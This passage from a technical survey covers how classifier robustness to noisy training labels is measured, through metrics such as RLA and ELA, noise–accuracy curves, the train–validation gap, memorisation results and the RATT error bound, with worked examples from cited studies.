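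### The ten text classifiers at 30% flips

RLA and ELA can also be calculated from the category accuracies that Mishra and colleagues reported for film reviews. The table uses their figures for clean labels and for 30% flipped labels, and the results are rounded.

| Category | A0 | A30 | RLA | (100 − A0)/A0 | ELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs | 86.25 | 82.93 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Naive | 81.96 | 75.40 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
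| Transformers | 94.25 | 80.39 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| CNNs | 84.29 | 67.83 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

RLA ranks the models in the same order as MRAP, with the transformers third. ELA puts the transformers second, just behind the LSTMs, because the transformers' high starting accuracy offsets most of their loss. One more point of accuracy for the transformers with 30% of the labels flipped would close the gap, and equivalent runs in that experiment typically differ by a point or two.

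The best model in a category can change with the noise level, so only the LSTM row compares a model with itself. Calculating the measures for each model separately avoids this problem, but the rankings then depend heavily on which of the study's two sets of accuracies is used. With the maximum accuracies, RoBERTa ranks first of the ten classifiers by ELA and sixth by RLA. With the category figures, it ranks sixth by ELA and last by RLA.

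### What is wrong with ELA

A model can have a better ELA than another even though it loses more accuracy under noise and ends up less accurate. By the maximum accuracies, BERT-base falls from 91.36% to 80.39%, while the word2vec average falls only from 80.76% to 80.53%. Yet BERT-base has the better ELA, 0.21 against 0.24. ELA divides by A0, the starting accuracy, so of two models with the same accuracy under noise, the one that started higher always gets the better ELA.

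The formula also gives the loss and the starting error equal weight, which probably doesn't suit everyone. A hospital that has paid specialists to check its labels cares mostly about A0. A company that trains on scraped labels, and knows about a tenth are wrong, needs A10 and has little use for A0.

Both measures depend on the noise level at which they are calculated. The 90% row of the 2022 results can stand in for a test at 10% noise. There the transformers' ELA is 0.06 and the LSTMs' is 0.16, while their RLA values are nearly equal. At 30% noise, the LSTMs are ahead on both measures. *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) describes a medical image classifier whose lead over its rivals widens as random noise increases from 30% to 50%, so a single figure from either level would be misleading about the other.

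### Using the whole curve

One remedy is to train at several noise levels and plot accuracy against noise. The curve often stays flat at first and then drops steeply. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018) derives such curves from the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new example the most common label among the k training examples most similar to it.

Suppose there are two classes, k = 15, and all 15 neighbours truly belong to the right class. The classifier makes a mistake only if at least eight of their labels are wrong. With random flips, the chance of that is almost zero at 10% noise, 5% at 30%, 21% at 40% and 50% at 50%. A test at 10% noise would therefore show almost nothing about where accuracy starts to drop. If the wrong labels are clustered, whole neighbourhoods are wrong and accuracy starts to drop at much lower noise levels. The paper found that neural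 networks follow the same pattern, though its predicted curves fit convolutional networks only roughly.

The area under a curve of test error against corruption strength summarizes the curve as a single number. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, measured test error at eleven strengths from 0 to 1, joined the points with straight lines and reported the area beneath. This area is the average error if every strength is equally likely.

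However, the area depends heavily on the range of flip rates it covers. Beyond 50% flips, a two-class model trained without any correction for noise learns the inverted rule, so an error of 15% at 20% flips becomes 85% at 80% flips, and the two average 50%. The area over the full range is therefore about 50% for any such model, good or bad. Hendrycks and colleagues found areas close to this in experiments where 5% of the training labels were guaranteed correct. An uncorrected LSTM had an area of 49.2% on IMDB, and an uncorrected word-averaging model had 50.2% on SST-2. Their method, which uses the trusted labels to estimate how the others were corrupted, reduced both to about 25%. The full range can therefore show whether a correction works, but a comparison of uncorrected two-class models should use only flip rates below 50%.

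When accuracy is averaged this way from 0 to 30% flips, again using the 90% row in place of 10%, the transformers score 89.5%, the LSTMs 85.0%, the naive models 78.8% and the CNNs 77.4%. This is a third ranking from the same table, now with the transformers first. Models with high accuracy throughout get a large area, so the area is better described as a measure of average performance under noise than of robustness.

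Mirylenka, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2016), in *On classifier behavior in the presence of mislabeling noise*, kept more of the curve's shape by fitting an S-shaped function to it. They measured noise by the balance of correct labels (S) and wrong ones (N) in the training set:

Z = ln((1 + S)/(1 + N))

With 1,000 examples, Z is 2.19 at 10% noise and 0 at 50%. The expected accuracy is then

f(Z) = m + (M − m) / (1 + b·e^(−c(Z − d)))

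Here m is the lowest accuracy, M is the highest, c sets how steeply accuracy climbs as the labels improve, and b and d together set where the climb happens. They also used the fitted curve to calculate an "active range", the noise levels at which accuracy is within the middle 90% of the interval from m to M. Cleaning the labels has little benefit if noise is expected to stay outside that range.

The experiments covered five kinds of classifier on 24 datasets at 20 noise levels from 0 to 95%, with ten random splits each and clean test labels. On average, the SVM's accuracy changed most steeply with noise, which fits its large losses in the comparison with C4.5.

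The fitted parameters describe a classifier well enough, but developers can't tell from them which classifier to prefer. Mirylenka and colleagues recommend a large distance between m and M, although they note that a classifier unaffected by noise would have a small one. m comes from noise levels of up to 95%, which few developers will encounter. Mirylenka and colleagues defend those levels with the example of a system whose user changes, so that most of its old labels no longer apply.

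### Comparing across datasets

A curve from one dataset may not apply to another, partly because datasets differ in their number of classes. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) gives a formula for the share of the labels' information that random errors destroy. When half of the labels are wrong, the share is 100% for two equally common classes but 78% for ten, because with ten classes the correct label is still nine times as common as any particular wrong one. *rSDNet* (2026) reports that, at the same error rate, networks trained with certain noise-resistant loss functions kept more than 95% accuracy on handwritten digits, which have ten classes. Some of those functions became unreliable on harder images.

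RLA has a similar problem. A two-class model that falls from 94% accuracy to guessing has an RLA of 0.47, while a ten-class model that does the same has an RLA of 0.89. *Robust Onion* (2026), which tests object detectors on degraded images, uses 1 − RLA and recommends it for comparisons across datasets on the grounds that it doesn't depend on absolute performance. That recommendation is easier to defend for detectors, whose scores can fall to nearly zero, than for classifiers with few classes. Even among detectors, the more accurate models generally had better relative scores in the paper's tests.

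### Weighing examples by difficulty

Two models can lose the same number of points on very different examples. A spam filter that starts to misjudge borderline newsletters is less worrying than one that starts to let through obvious fraud. Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Machine Learning Families using Instance-level IRT-Difficulty*, separated such cases with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty b for each example from a table of right and wrong answers:

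P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The constant a sets the steepness of the curve, and a model whose ability equals an example's difficulty has an even chance of getting it right. The study sorted the test examples by difficulty, added noise to the inputs and checked how often each of 18 models kept its original answer. Models usually changed their answers most often on hard examples, but there were exceptions. On a set of handwritten digits, one rule-based model assigned all 479 of the easiest examples to class "6", but only 256 of them after noise was added.

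This experiment disturbed the test inputs, not the training labels, so it offers a method for studying label noise but no results on it. It also compares a model's answers only with its own earlier answers, so a model that is consistently wrong scores as high as one that is consistently right. For label noise, developers could instead plot clean accuracy at each level of difficulty.

Estimating an example's difficulty requires trustworthy labels, because an easy example with a wrong label looks very hard. *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025) discusses earlier work on this problem, including an experiment that deliberately inserted false examples to test whether item response theory could be used to detect them.

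### What to report

The most useful result is the full curve of clean accuracy, starting with the original labels and including several noise levels that users are likely to meet. The noise rate should be the share of labels that are wrong. For example, the "uniform" corruption of Hendrycks and colleagues replaces 30% of the labels with random ones at a strength of 0.3, but in a two-class task half of those replacements are correct by chance.

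Each point on the curve needs repeated runs, with new random flips and new starting parameters. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), which degrades training images instead of labels, repeats every level ten times and reports the mean and standard deviation. Repeating runs gets expensive for large models. Hendrycks and colleagues trained over 500 networks for their experiments on small colour images alone. If money is short, three runs at each of four noise levels would be more informative than one run at each of twelve, because a one-point gap between single runs could be due to chance.

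Anyone who still wants a single score can report it with the accuracies used to calculate it, because an ELA of 0.21 could describe a model whose accuracy fell from 94% to 80% or one whose accuracy stayed just under 83%.

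## The gap between training and validation accuracy

Measures such as RLA describe how much accuracy a model loses when its training labels are wrong. The train–validation gap, which is training accuracy minus validation accuracy, can help explain the loss. With correct labels, a large gap is a sign of overfitting, which means the model has fitted details of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones. With wrong training labels, a model that has learned the true rule perfectly has a negative gap on a clean validation set, rather than a gap of zero, because it disagrees with the wrong labels it was trained on.

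### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. The collection has 50,000 photographs for training and 10,000 held back. Because the new labels were random, no network could learn a rule that predicts them from the images. Zhang and colleagues kept their usual training settings but switched off regularisation, the techniques that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely.

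| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | True | 100.0 | 85.8 | 14.3 |
| Small Inception | Random | 100.0 | 9.8 | 90.2 |
| Small AlexNet | True | 100.0 | 76.1 | 23.9 |
| Small AlexNet | Random | 99.8 | 9.9 | 90.0 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | True | 100.0 | 52.4 | 47.6 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | Random | 100.0 | 10.5 | 89.5 |

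The networks fitted random labels about as well as true ones. Even on ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. You therefore can't tell from training accuracy whether the labels made sense. The gap is larger with random labels, but the fully connected network had a gap of 48 points even with true labels, so a large gap is weak evidence that labels are wrong.

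Before this experiment, the usual explanation for why networks work on new data was that the model family is too simple to fit noise, or that regularisation prevents it from doing so. Ten years later, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still draws the same lesson, that the networks can fit noise yet do well on natural data.

### Patterns before noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with random labels on 20% to 80% of the training examples. Validation accuracy peaked while training accuracy was still low, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels.

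Two further experiments support the idea that networks learn shared patterns first. Arpit and colleagues trained 100 networks from different starting points for a single pass through the data. With real labels, the networks classified many examples correctly in almost every run and others incorrectly in almost every run, which suggests that some examples fit a simple pattern and some don't. With random labels, the examples differed much less in how often the networks classified them correctly. Arpit and colleagues also measured the share of validation images whose predicted class changed after a tiny change to the pixels. That share rose as the networks went from learning real patterns to fitting noise, a sign that the boundaries between classes were becoming more complicated.

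Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured the same process by training a fully connected network on MNIST ten times at each noise rate. At 40% noise, the network matched 59.1% of its training labels after five passes and gave the true digit for 95.7% of the mislabelled training images. Its clean test accuracy peaked at about the same time, at 96.5%. After 200 passes, it matched 98.7% of its training labels, but its clean test accuracy had fallen to 65.9%. The gap, training accuracy minus clean test accuracy, had gone from −37 points to +33.

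This order is common but not universal. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019) tested networks on images with real label errors from web searches and found that networks may not learn patterns first, in which case stopping early may not help much. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers quickly reached 100% training accuracy, learning the wrong answers faster than the right ones, and only much later became good at new problems.

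### The gap to expect without memorisation

Take two classes, random noise at rate η in the training labels, and a validation set with correct labels. A model has clean validation accuracy v. If it has memorised nothing, it is equally accurate on the training inputs, and its mistakes there have no connection with the label errors. The earlier formula for noisy accuracy therefore also gives its training accuracy:

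training accuracy = v(1 − η) + (1 − v)η

Subtracting v gives the expected gap:

gap = η(1 − 2v)

The predicted gap is negative for any model more accurate than a coin toss. With K classes and evenly spread errors, it is η(1 − Kv)/(K − 1), where η is the fraction of wrong training labels and v is the validation accuracy. For Baygorrea and Gomes's network at its peak, with K = 10, η = 0.4 and v = 0.965, the formula gives −38.4 percentage points. The measured gap was −37.4 points.

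If the validation labels contain the same random noise, both accuracies follow the same formula and the expected gap is zero, whatever v is.

The table applies this to three idealised two-class models at 30% noise. In the third row, the label errors follow a rule that the model can learn, and the noisy validation set contains the same errors.

| Model | Training accuracy | Clean validation accuracy | Gap, clean set | Noisy validation accuracy | Gap, noisy set |
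|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned the true rule | 70 | 100 | −30 | 70 | 0 |
| Memorised random errors | 100 | 70 | +30 | 58 | +42 |
| Learned a systematic error | 100 | 70 | +30 | 100 | 0 |

The memoriser fits every training label and mislabels 30% of new inputs, the same as the error rate in its training labels. Its mistakes are independent of the errors in the noisy validation labels. Its prediction and the validation label are both right 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they match 58% of the time.

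Many real networks that fit wrong labels repeat the same kinds of errors on new inputs, even though they could fit those labels and still classify new inputs correctly. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, sorted CIFAR-10 into animals and objects, relabelled 30% of the cats as objects, and trained a large image network until it fitted every label. On new images, the network classified roughly 30% of cats as objects and mostly classified the other animals correctly, although the only labels it was trained on were "animal" and "object".

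In *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019) derived a general formula for a memoriser's accuracy against noisy labels, (1 − η)² + η²/(K − 1), where η is the noise rate and K is the number of classes. They trained a deep network on half of a corrupted CIFAR-10 and tested it on the other half, and its accuracy followed the formula closely. Baygorrea and Gomes's networks also performed much like memorisers. At noise rates of 20, 40, 60 and 80%, they ended with clean accuracies of 85.5, 65.9, 43.0 and 20.0%, close to the 80, 60, 40 and 20% expected of a perfect memoriser.

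Nakkiran and Bansal also found exceptions. Random forests, groups of networks that vote, and nearest-neighbour classifiers that use several neighbours all came closer to the true rule. Each voter repeats some label errors, but not the same ones as the others, so the majority is usually right.

The memoriser's gap of +30 points on the clean set understates how much it differs from a model that has memorised nothing. At v = 70%, such a model would have a gap of −12, so the memoriser's excess is 42 points. Its gap on the noisy set is also 42 points. Under random noise, the excess always equals the noisy-set gap, because a model that has memorised nothing scores the same on its training labels as on new labels with the same noise. A developer whose validation set has the same random noise as the training set can therefore measure the excess directly, without knowing η.

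The excess includes more than wrong labels. Let c be the share of correctly labelled training examples that the model fits, and m the share of mislabelled ones for which it gives the recorded label. Then, for two classes,

excess = (1 − η)(c − v) + η(m − (1 − v))

For the memoriser, each term is 21 points, so half of its excess comes from correctly labelled examples. It gets all of these right in training but would get only 70% right if they were new. Researchers who flipped the labels themselves can measure m directly. Baygorrea and Gomes found that it was 98% at the end of their runs with 40% label noise. Developers who don't know which labels are wrong can add randomly labelled examples of their own, as the RATT method does.

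### The gap table of the 2022 study

Mishra and colleagues published the gaps for their ten text classifiers on IMDB and SST-2. They flipped only the training labels, so the formula for a clean validation set applies. The last column below shows the expected gap at 30% flips, calculated from each model's maximum validation accuracy. They don't say which dataset that maximum comes from, so the expected gaps are only a guide.

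| Model | IMDB, 0% | IMDB, 30% | IMDB, 50% | SST-2, 0% | SST-2, 30% | SST-2, 50% | Expected, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 13.7 | 20.4 | 21.4 | 14.0 | −1.6 | 5.6 | −8.8 |
| word2vec average | 3.5 | −12.3 | −0.3 | 3.7 | −17.1 | 0.0 | −18.3 |
| GloVe average | −1.2 | −6.6 | −0.2 | 4.7 | −15.8 | 1.3 | −17.6 |
| word2vec LSTM | 6.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 10.4 | −15.6 | 1.5 | −19.8 |
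| GloVe LSTM | 8.4 | −8.3 | 26.9 | 12.8 | −11.2 | 3.7 | −19.0 |
| word2vec CNN | 8.8 | 15.2 | 50.5 | 13.3 | 5.9 | 13.9 | −13.7 |
| GloVe CNN | 9.2 | 22.6 | 48.2 | 14.4 | 1.3 | 18.2 | −13.8 |
| BERT-base | 7.9 | −0.7 | −0.2 | 7.4 | −8.5 | 0.9 | −18.2 |
| BERT-large | 2.0 | −7.6 | 0.0 | 5.1 | −15.6 | −0.7 | −22.8 |
| RoBERTa | 2.0 | −22.8 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | −0.9 | −23.2 |

With 30% of IMDB labels flipped, RoBERTa's gap is −22.8 points. This is close to the −23.2 expected from a model that memorised nothing, if RoBERTa's reported accuracy of 88.65% is from IMDB. The study's other accuracy figure for RoBERTa at this noise level, 69.75%, would imply a training accuracy of 46.9%, which is worse than guessing, so 88.65% is more likely to be the IMDB figure. This suggests that RoBERTa learned to judge reviews and memorised almost nothing.

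The GloVe CNN has a gap of +22.6 points on IMDB, 36 points above the expected gap. If its maximum accuracy of 72.92% is from IMDB, it matched 95.5% of its training labels and so behaved almost like the memoriser in the idealised table.

The gap is easiest to interpret at 50% flips. Every model has a validation accuracy of about 50% there, so the expected gap is zero and any excess is fitted noise. The two CNNs have gaps of 48 and 50 points on IMDB, so they must have fitted nearly all of their random labels, as the image networks did in 2016. The transformers have gaps of about zero, but this may not be a sign of resistance. RoBERTa and BERT-large seem to have given every review the same label at this noise level, which also produces a gap of about zero.

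Mishra and colleagues write that a higher gap indicates overfitting, which is reasonable for the 0% columns, where the expected gap is zero. By that standard, BERT-base and the word2vec LSTM would look almost ideal on IMDB at 30% flips, with gaps of −0.7 and +0.4. But both gaps are 17 to 20 points above the value expected for the models' accuracy, so the models had probably fitted many wrong labels.

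The simple reading can also be wrong when no model has memorised any labels. At 30% noise, a model with 95% clean accuracy should have a gap of −27 percentage points, and a model with 60% should have a gap of −6. The weaker model's gap is 21 points higher only because it has learned less.

The 70% runs appear to repeat the 30% runs with the class names swapped, so their gaps should be similar if single runs are reliable. Of the 20 pairs, nine agree within 2 points, including the GloVe CNN on IMDB (22.6 and 23.7), but four differ by more than 10 points. The largest change is RoBERTa's gap on IMDB, which goes from −22.8 to +14.9. Adding 14.9 to RoBERTa's maximum validation accuracy at 70% flips, 50.86%, gives a training accuracy of 65.8%, the same as at 30%. If both figures are from IMDB, RoBERTa may have trained normally there and something may have gone wrong in the evaluation, which would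 weaken the explanation that training failed.

Mishra and colleagues also suggest including the gap in a future metric, for developers who can't get a validation set free of wrong labels. This could work under random noise, because the gap on a noisy set directly measures the excess, but it would fail under systematic errors.

### What the gap misses

A model that learns a systematic error and a model that learns the true rule both have a gap of zero on a validation set with the same error. The gap on such a set would therefore not reveal that the email filter had copied its labelling script's mistake about newsletters. A clean validation set exposes the error, but the filter's gap of +30 then matches the memoriser's. Telling all three models apart requires both sets, since the memoriser's gap on the noisy set is +42.

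Some models memorise wrong labels without getting worse on new inputs. At 30% noise, such a model scores 100% on both the training set and a clean validation set. Its gap of zero looks healthy, although it has memorised every wrong label. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes language models like this, trained on data that included additions with wrong sums, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first learned to add, and gave the correct sums even for these problems. Later they memorised the wrong sums, and by the end they reproduced nearly all the training labels, both correct and wrong, and were nearly perfect on the validation set. If the validation set were also 30% noisy, the model in the first example would score 70% on it, and the gap of +30 would reveal the memorisation.

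The gap can also understate the damage. Chen, Liao and colleagues used data augmentation, training the network on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of each image, which makes individual labels harder to fit. At 70% noise, the network matched only 58% of its training labels, but it still repeated the label errors on new images about as often as they occurred in training. Their formula gives an accuracy of 14% on new images with noisy labels, so the gap is 44 points. A network that had fitted every training label would do equally badly on new images but have a gap of 86 points.

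### Stopping early and regularising

If a network learns patterns before it memorises noise, stopping training in time should prevent the memorisation without losing the patterns. Baygorrea and Gomes's networks reached their best clean accuracy after three to six passes through the training data and started to memorise after about ten. At 40% noise, stopping at the peak would have avoided a 30-point drop in accuracy. Finding the peak without clean labels is a separate problem.

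The gap may give some warning of memorisation. *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback-truth gap* (2026) used measurements from the first 15 passes to predict which of 100 networks, trained with 40% of the labels wrong, would memorise their labels after pass 35. The slope of the gap alone reached an AUC of 0.88, which means that, given one network that went on to memorise and one that didn't, the slope could be used to identify the one that memorised 88% of the time.

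Large networks may not need early stopping. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 2,800 images of each, plus 1,400 images of cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. The smaller and shallower networks became less accurate on new images of cats and dogs as they fitted the cars. The larger, deeper ones reached their best accuracy on new images after they had fitted every car, and hardly declined afterwards. The same held when the random labels were on cats and dogs instead.

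Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also proved that this can happen in a simpler model, which classifies an input by its similarity to the training examples. The outcome depends on the balance between the part of the model that learns the shared rule and the part that fits individual labels. At one particular balance, fitting every label gives a lower test error than stopping training at any earlier point. They do not establish how deep networks would reach a similar balance.

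This is hard to reconcile with Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments, in which a large network repeated more of the label errors on new images the longer it trained. The amount of noise may explain part of the difference. When 20% of the cat and dog images have random labels, only about half of those labels are wrong, so about 10% of all the images are mislabeled.

The exact stopping point seems to matter less for pretrained language models. Tänzer and colleagues drew this conclusion from BERT's long plateau, and they found RoBERTa even more resistant to noise during this phase. RoBERTa's gap of −22.8 on IMDB is what we would expect if training stopped on such a plateau.

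Regularisation slows memorisation but rarely prevents it. Zhang and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and one other common technique, and it still fitted 91.2% of its random labels. Arpit and colleagues compared several techniques on CIFAR-10 and found that dropout best limited the fitting of random labels without lowering accuracy on real ones. When Song and colleagues combined dropout with three other standard techniques at 40% label noise, test accuracy stayed well below that of a network trained on clean labels.

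When regularisation works, it reduces the noise in the model's predictions on both training and new inputs. Nakkiran and Bansal showed this for a similarity-based classifier on MNIST. As they strengthened the regularisation, the classifier's predictions on both sets moved closer to the true labels, and the pattern of mistakes on one set remained almost identical to the pattern on the other.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a technique aimed more directly at memorisation. On ImageNet with 10% label noise, it lowered an image transformer's training accuracy on the mislabelled images, while accuracy on the others stayed high. The paper rightly counts the smaller gap as an improvement, but the target should be negative, not zero. With 1,000 classes and a noise rate of η, a network with clean accuracy v that memorises nothing should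 have a gap of about −ηv, which is −6 points here if v is 60%.

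## Adding randomly labelled data to bound true error

Developers can gauge how much a model memorises by adding randomly labelled examples to its training set and measuring how many of those it fits. In *RATT*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021) used this idea to derive a guaranteed upper limit on a model's error on new data. If the model fits the real labels well but not the random ones, that error is probably low.

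An older bound on true error also uses random labels. It adds the training error to Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best-fitting model in a family can match coin-flip labels. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains that this bound is uninformative for any family that can fit such noise, including the image networks that Zhang and colleagues tested. RATT avoids the problem by measuring how well one trained model did fit random labels, rather than how well some model in its family could.

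### The procedure

RATT stands for "randomly assign, train and track":

1. Take n labelled examples and collect m unlabelled ones from the same source.
2. Give each unlabelled example a label at random, by coin toss if there are two classes.
3. Mix the two sets and train the model in the usual way.
4. During training, track the error on the labelled examples and the error on the randomly labelled ones separately.
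5. Put the two errors into the bound.

Unlabelled examples are usually cheap, and the developer doesn't have to hold back any labelled ones for validation. The method suits neural networks because they tend to learn shared patterns before they fit individual labels. For part of the training run, the error on the original labelled data is often low while the error on the randomly labelled data is still high.

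### The two-class bound

Let L be the model's error on the labelled training examples and R its error on the randomly labelled ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ L + (1 − 2R) + (√2·R + 2 + m/(2n)) × √(ln(4/δ)/m)

The first term is ordinary training error, and the second is a penalty for fitting noise. A model that has memorised none of the random labels gets about half of them wrong, so R is about 50% and the penalty is close to zero. Each point by which R falls below 50% adds two points to the bound. The last term accounts for chance in which examples and labels were drawn, and it shrinks as m grows.

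Suppose a model has 2% error on 40,000 labelled examples (n) and 45% error on 5,000 randomly labelled ones (m), and the developer accepts a 10% risk that the bound fails (δ = 0.1). The penalty is 1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.10. The sampling term is (0.64 + 2 + 0.06) × 0.027, or about 0.073. Adding these to the 2% error bounds the true error at about 19%. The table compares this model with three others, using the same n, m and δ.

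| Model | L | R | Penalty | Sampling term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 2 | 45 | 10 | 7.3 | 19.3 |
| Has memorised no random labels | 2 | 50 | 0 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Has memorised most random labels | 2 | 5 | 90 | 5.8 | 97.8 |
| Gives every input the same label | 50 | 50 | 0 | 7.5 | 57.5 |

The third model may be excellent or terrible on new data, and an error bound of 98% is too loose to show which. The last model resists noise perfectly but has learned nothing, and its bound is poor because its error on the labelled data is high.

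A validation set gives a much tighter bound if correct labels are available. With 5,000 correctly labelled examples and the same 10% risk that the bound fails, the true error is at most the validation error plus 1.5 points.

The sampling term also assumes the developer evaluates the bound once. Anyone who checks it after each of 100 passes through the data and keeps the best result should divide δ by 100, which raises the term in the worked example from 7.3 to 11 points.

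### Why the bound holds

The proof has three steps, which are easiest to follow with the numbers from the worked example.

The first step compares how often a model matches wrong labels in the training set and on new examples. Suppose a model misclassifies 12% of new inputs in a two-class problem. If all the new inputs had the wrong label, the model would match 12% of those labels. It should match at least 12% of the wrong labels it was trained on, because training rewards it for matching them. The true error is therefore at most the share of wrong training labels that the model matches, apart from sampling error.

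Nobody knows which coin-flip labels are wrong, so the second step works out that share indirectly. About half of the random labels are correct by chance, so R is roughly the average of the model's error on the correct half and its error on the wrong half.

The third step is to estimate the model's error on the correct half. Those examples come from the same source as the labelled ones and also have true labels, and the training algorithm has no information that distinguishes the two groups, so the model's error on them should be close to L, or 2%. For R to be 45%, the model's error on the wrong half must then be 88%, which means that it matches 12% of the wrong labels. This is the bound without the sampling term, L + 1 − 2R = 0.12.

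The first step needs a more careful argument, because the model has adapted to those particular wrong labels. Suppose training finds the classifier f with the fewest mistakes on the mixed data. Let g be the classifier that would be best if an unlimited supply of new mislabelled examples replaced those in the training set. Then f does at least as well as g on the actual data, and g does at least as well as f on the hypothetical data. Adding these two inequalities cancels the errors on correctly labelled examples and shows that f's error on its own wrong labels is at most its error on new wrong labels, plus the difference between g's errors on the two. That difference is only sampling error, since the choice of g didn't depend on the particular wrong labels in the training set.

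The size of the model family doesn't appear in the bound because this argument only has to account for chance in the results of g, rather than for every classifier the algorithm might have picked, as the older theory does.

### More than two classes

With k classes, the bound becomes much weaker. Min, Ge and Tai (2022), in *Why the pseudo label based semi-supervised learning algorithm is effective?*, restate it as

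true error ≤ L + (k − 1) − k·R + c × √(ln(4/δ)/(2m))

where c can be as large as 2k + √k + m/(n√k). A model that ignores the random labels has an R of 90% with ten classes, and every point below that adds ten points to the bound. The reason is that a wrong prediction now matches a wrong label only one time in nine. A small number of matches is therefore consistent with a large true error.

The sampling term also grows with the number of classes. With 5,000 random examples, it is about 7 points for two classes and about 45 for ten. With 100 classes, reducing it to 10 points would take about eight million random examples.

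### Results on images and film reviews

*RATT* (2021) tested fully connected and convolutional networks on images, and two text classifiers on IMDB film reviews. The text classifiers were BERT and an LSTM that used ELMo vectors, which represent a word differently depending on the sentence around it. For BERT, the predicted accuracy was 79.8%, about 8 points below its actual accuracy of 88.04% on new reviews.

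Garg and colleagues report that their bound tracks actual performance closely. That fairly describes how the predictions move, but the main results table leaves out the sampling term of 30.7 points, which is about what the formula above gives for ten classes and 10,500 random examples. Once this term is subtracted, a predicted accuracy of 80% would guarantee only about 49%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, the bound was vacuous, meaning that it ruled out nothing, because even 50,000 random examples, as many as the dataset has training images, would leave a sampling term of more than 100 points.

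Getting the guarantee also lowers accuracy somewhat. BERT's best accuracy on the reviews was 92.45%, about 4 points higher than the model with the guarantee. A developer could discard the random examples afterwards and train again, which would probably give a better model, but the bound wouldn't cover it.

Other methods for getting informative bounds have a similar drawback. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) describes earlier guarantees for language models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA2, which relied on compressing the network or reducing its numerical precision. These guarantees apply to the modified network and may not hold for the original. RATT changes the training data instead of the network.

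### The extra assumption for deep networks

Garg and colleagues proved their theorem for algorithms that find the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the training data, and extended it to linear classifiers trained by gradient descent. Neither result covers deep networks. Developers train these networks by reducing a smooth loss rather than the number of mistakes, and they often stop before the loss reaches a minimum.

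For these networks, Garg and colleagues assume the result of the first step instead of proving it. They assume that a network's error on the wrong labels in its training set is at most its error on new mislabelled examples plus a margin that shrinks as m grows. Min and colleagues consider this true in almost all cases because deep networks tend to overfit their training data.

With ordinary training, the assumption is very plausible. Each training step on a mislabelled example pushes the network towards the wrong label, so it would be odd if the network matched those labels less often than ones it had never seen. But the assumption is unproven, and a developer can check it only with correct labels for new examples, which would also let them measure the true error directly.

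The assumption is less safe when the training method is designed to resist noise. In an extreme case, a network could recognise the random examples and always predict the opposite of their recorded labels. R would then be 100%, and the bound would be negative, which is impossible for an error rate. A milder version could produce a believable bound that is too low.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* shows how this could happen. It adds a second output layer to a network and trains that layer to predict a random label for each training example, while the rest of the network learns only the real labels. On ImageNet, the extra layer eventually predicted about 70% of the random labels for an image transformer, so the network's internal features had become specific enough to identify individual images. Penalising the network whenever the extra layer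 succeeded reduced that layer's accuracy to chance in two experiments. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5% on ImageNet but fell on CIFAR-100, where the paper used a different network.

The technique doesn't use RATT's bound, but the CIFAR-100 result suggests that a model's failure on random labels is poor evidence of accuracy if the model was trained to fail on them.

### Good models that fit the noise

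RATT is most useful if the best model is one that hasn't yet fitted the random labels. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) reports this pattern, with test error lowest just before the network began to fit many mislabelled examples.

The larger, deeper networks that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová tested don't follow this pattern. They were most accurate after fitting every random label. The result also held with a more typical training recipe, which included random crops and mirrored images. Five kinds of network, each with about 2.7 million parameters, stayed close to their best test accuracy for hundreds of passes over the training data after fitting all the random labels.

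R is zero for such a network, so RATT's bound on its true error is above 100%. The bound is still valid, but it is too loose to distinguish this network from one that has only memorised its training data. A developer who wanted a useful guarantee would have to stop training earlier and accept a less accurate model.

### Wrong labels in the labelled set

The "true error" in the theorem is the error on new examples labelled the same way as the n labelled ones. If those labels are wrong, the bound limits how often the model disagrees with wrong labels.

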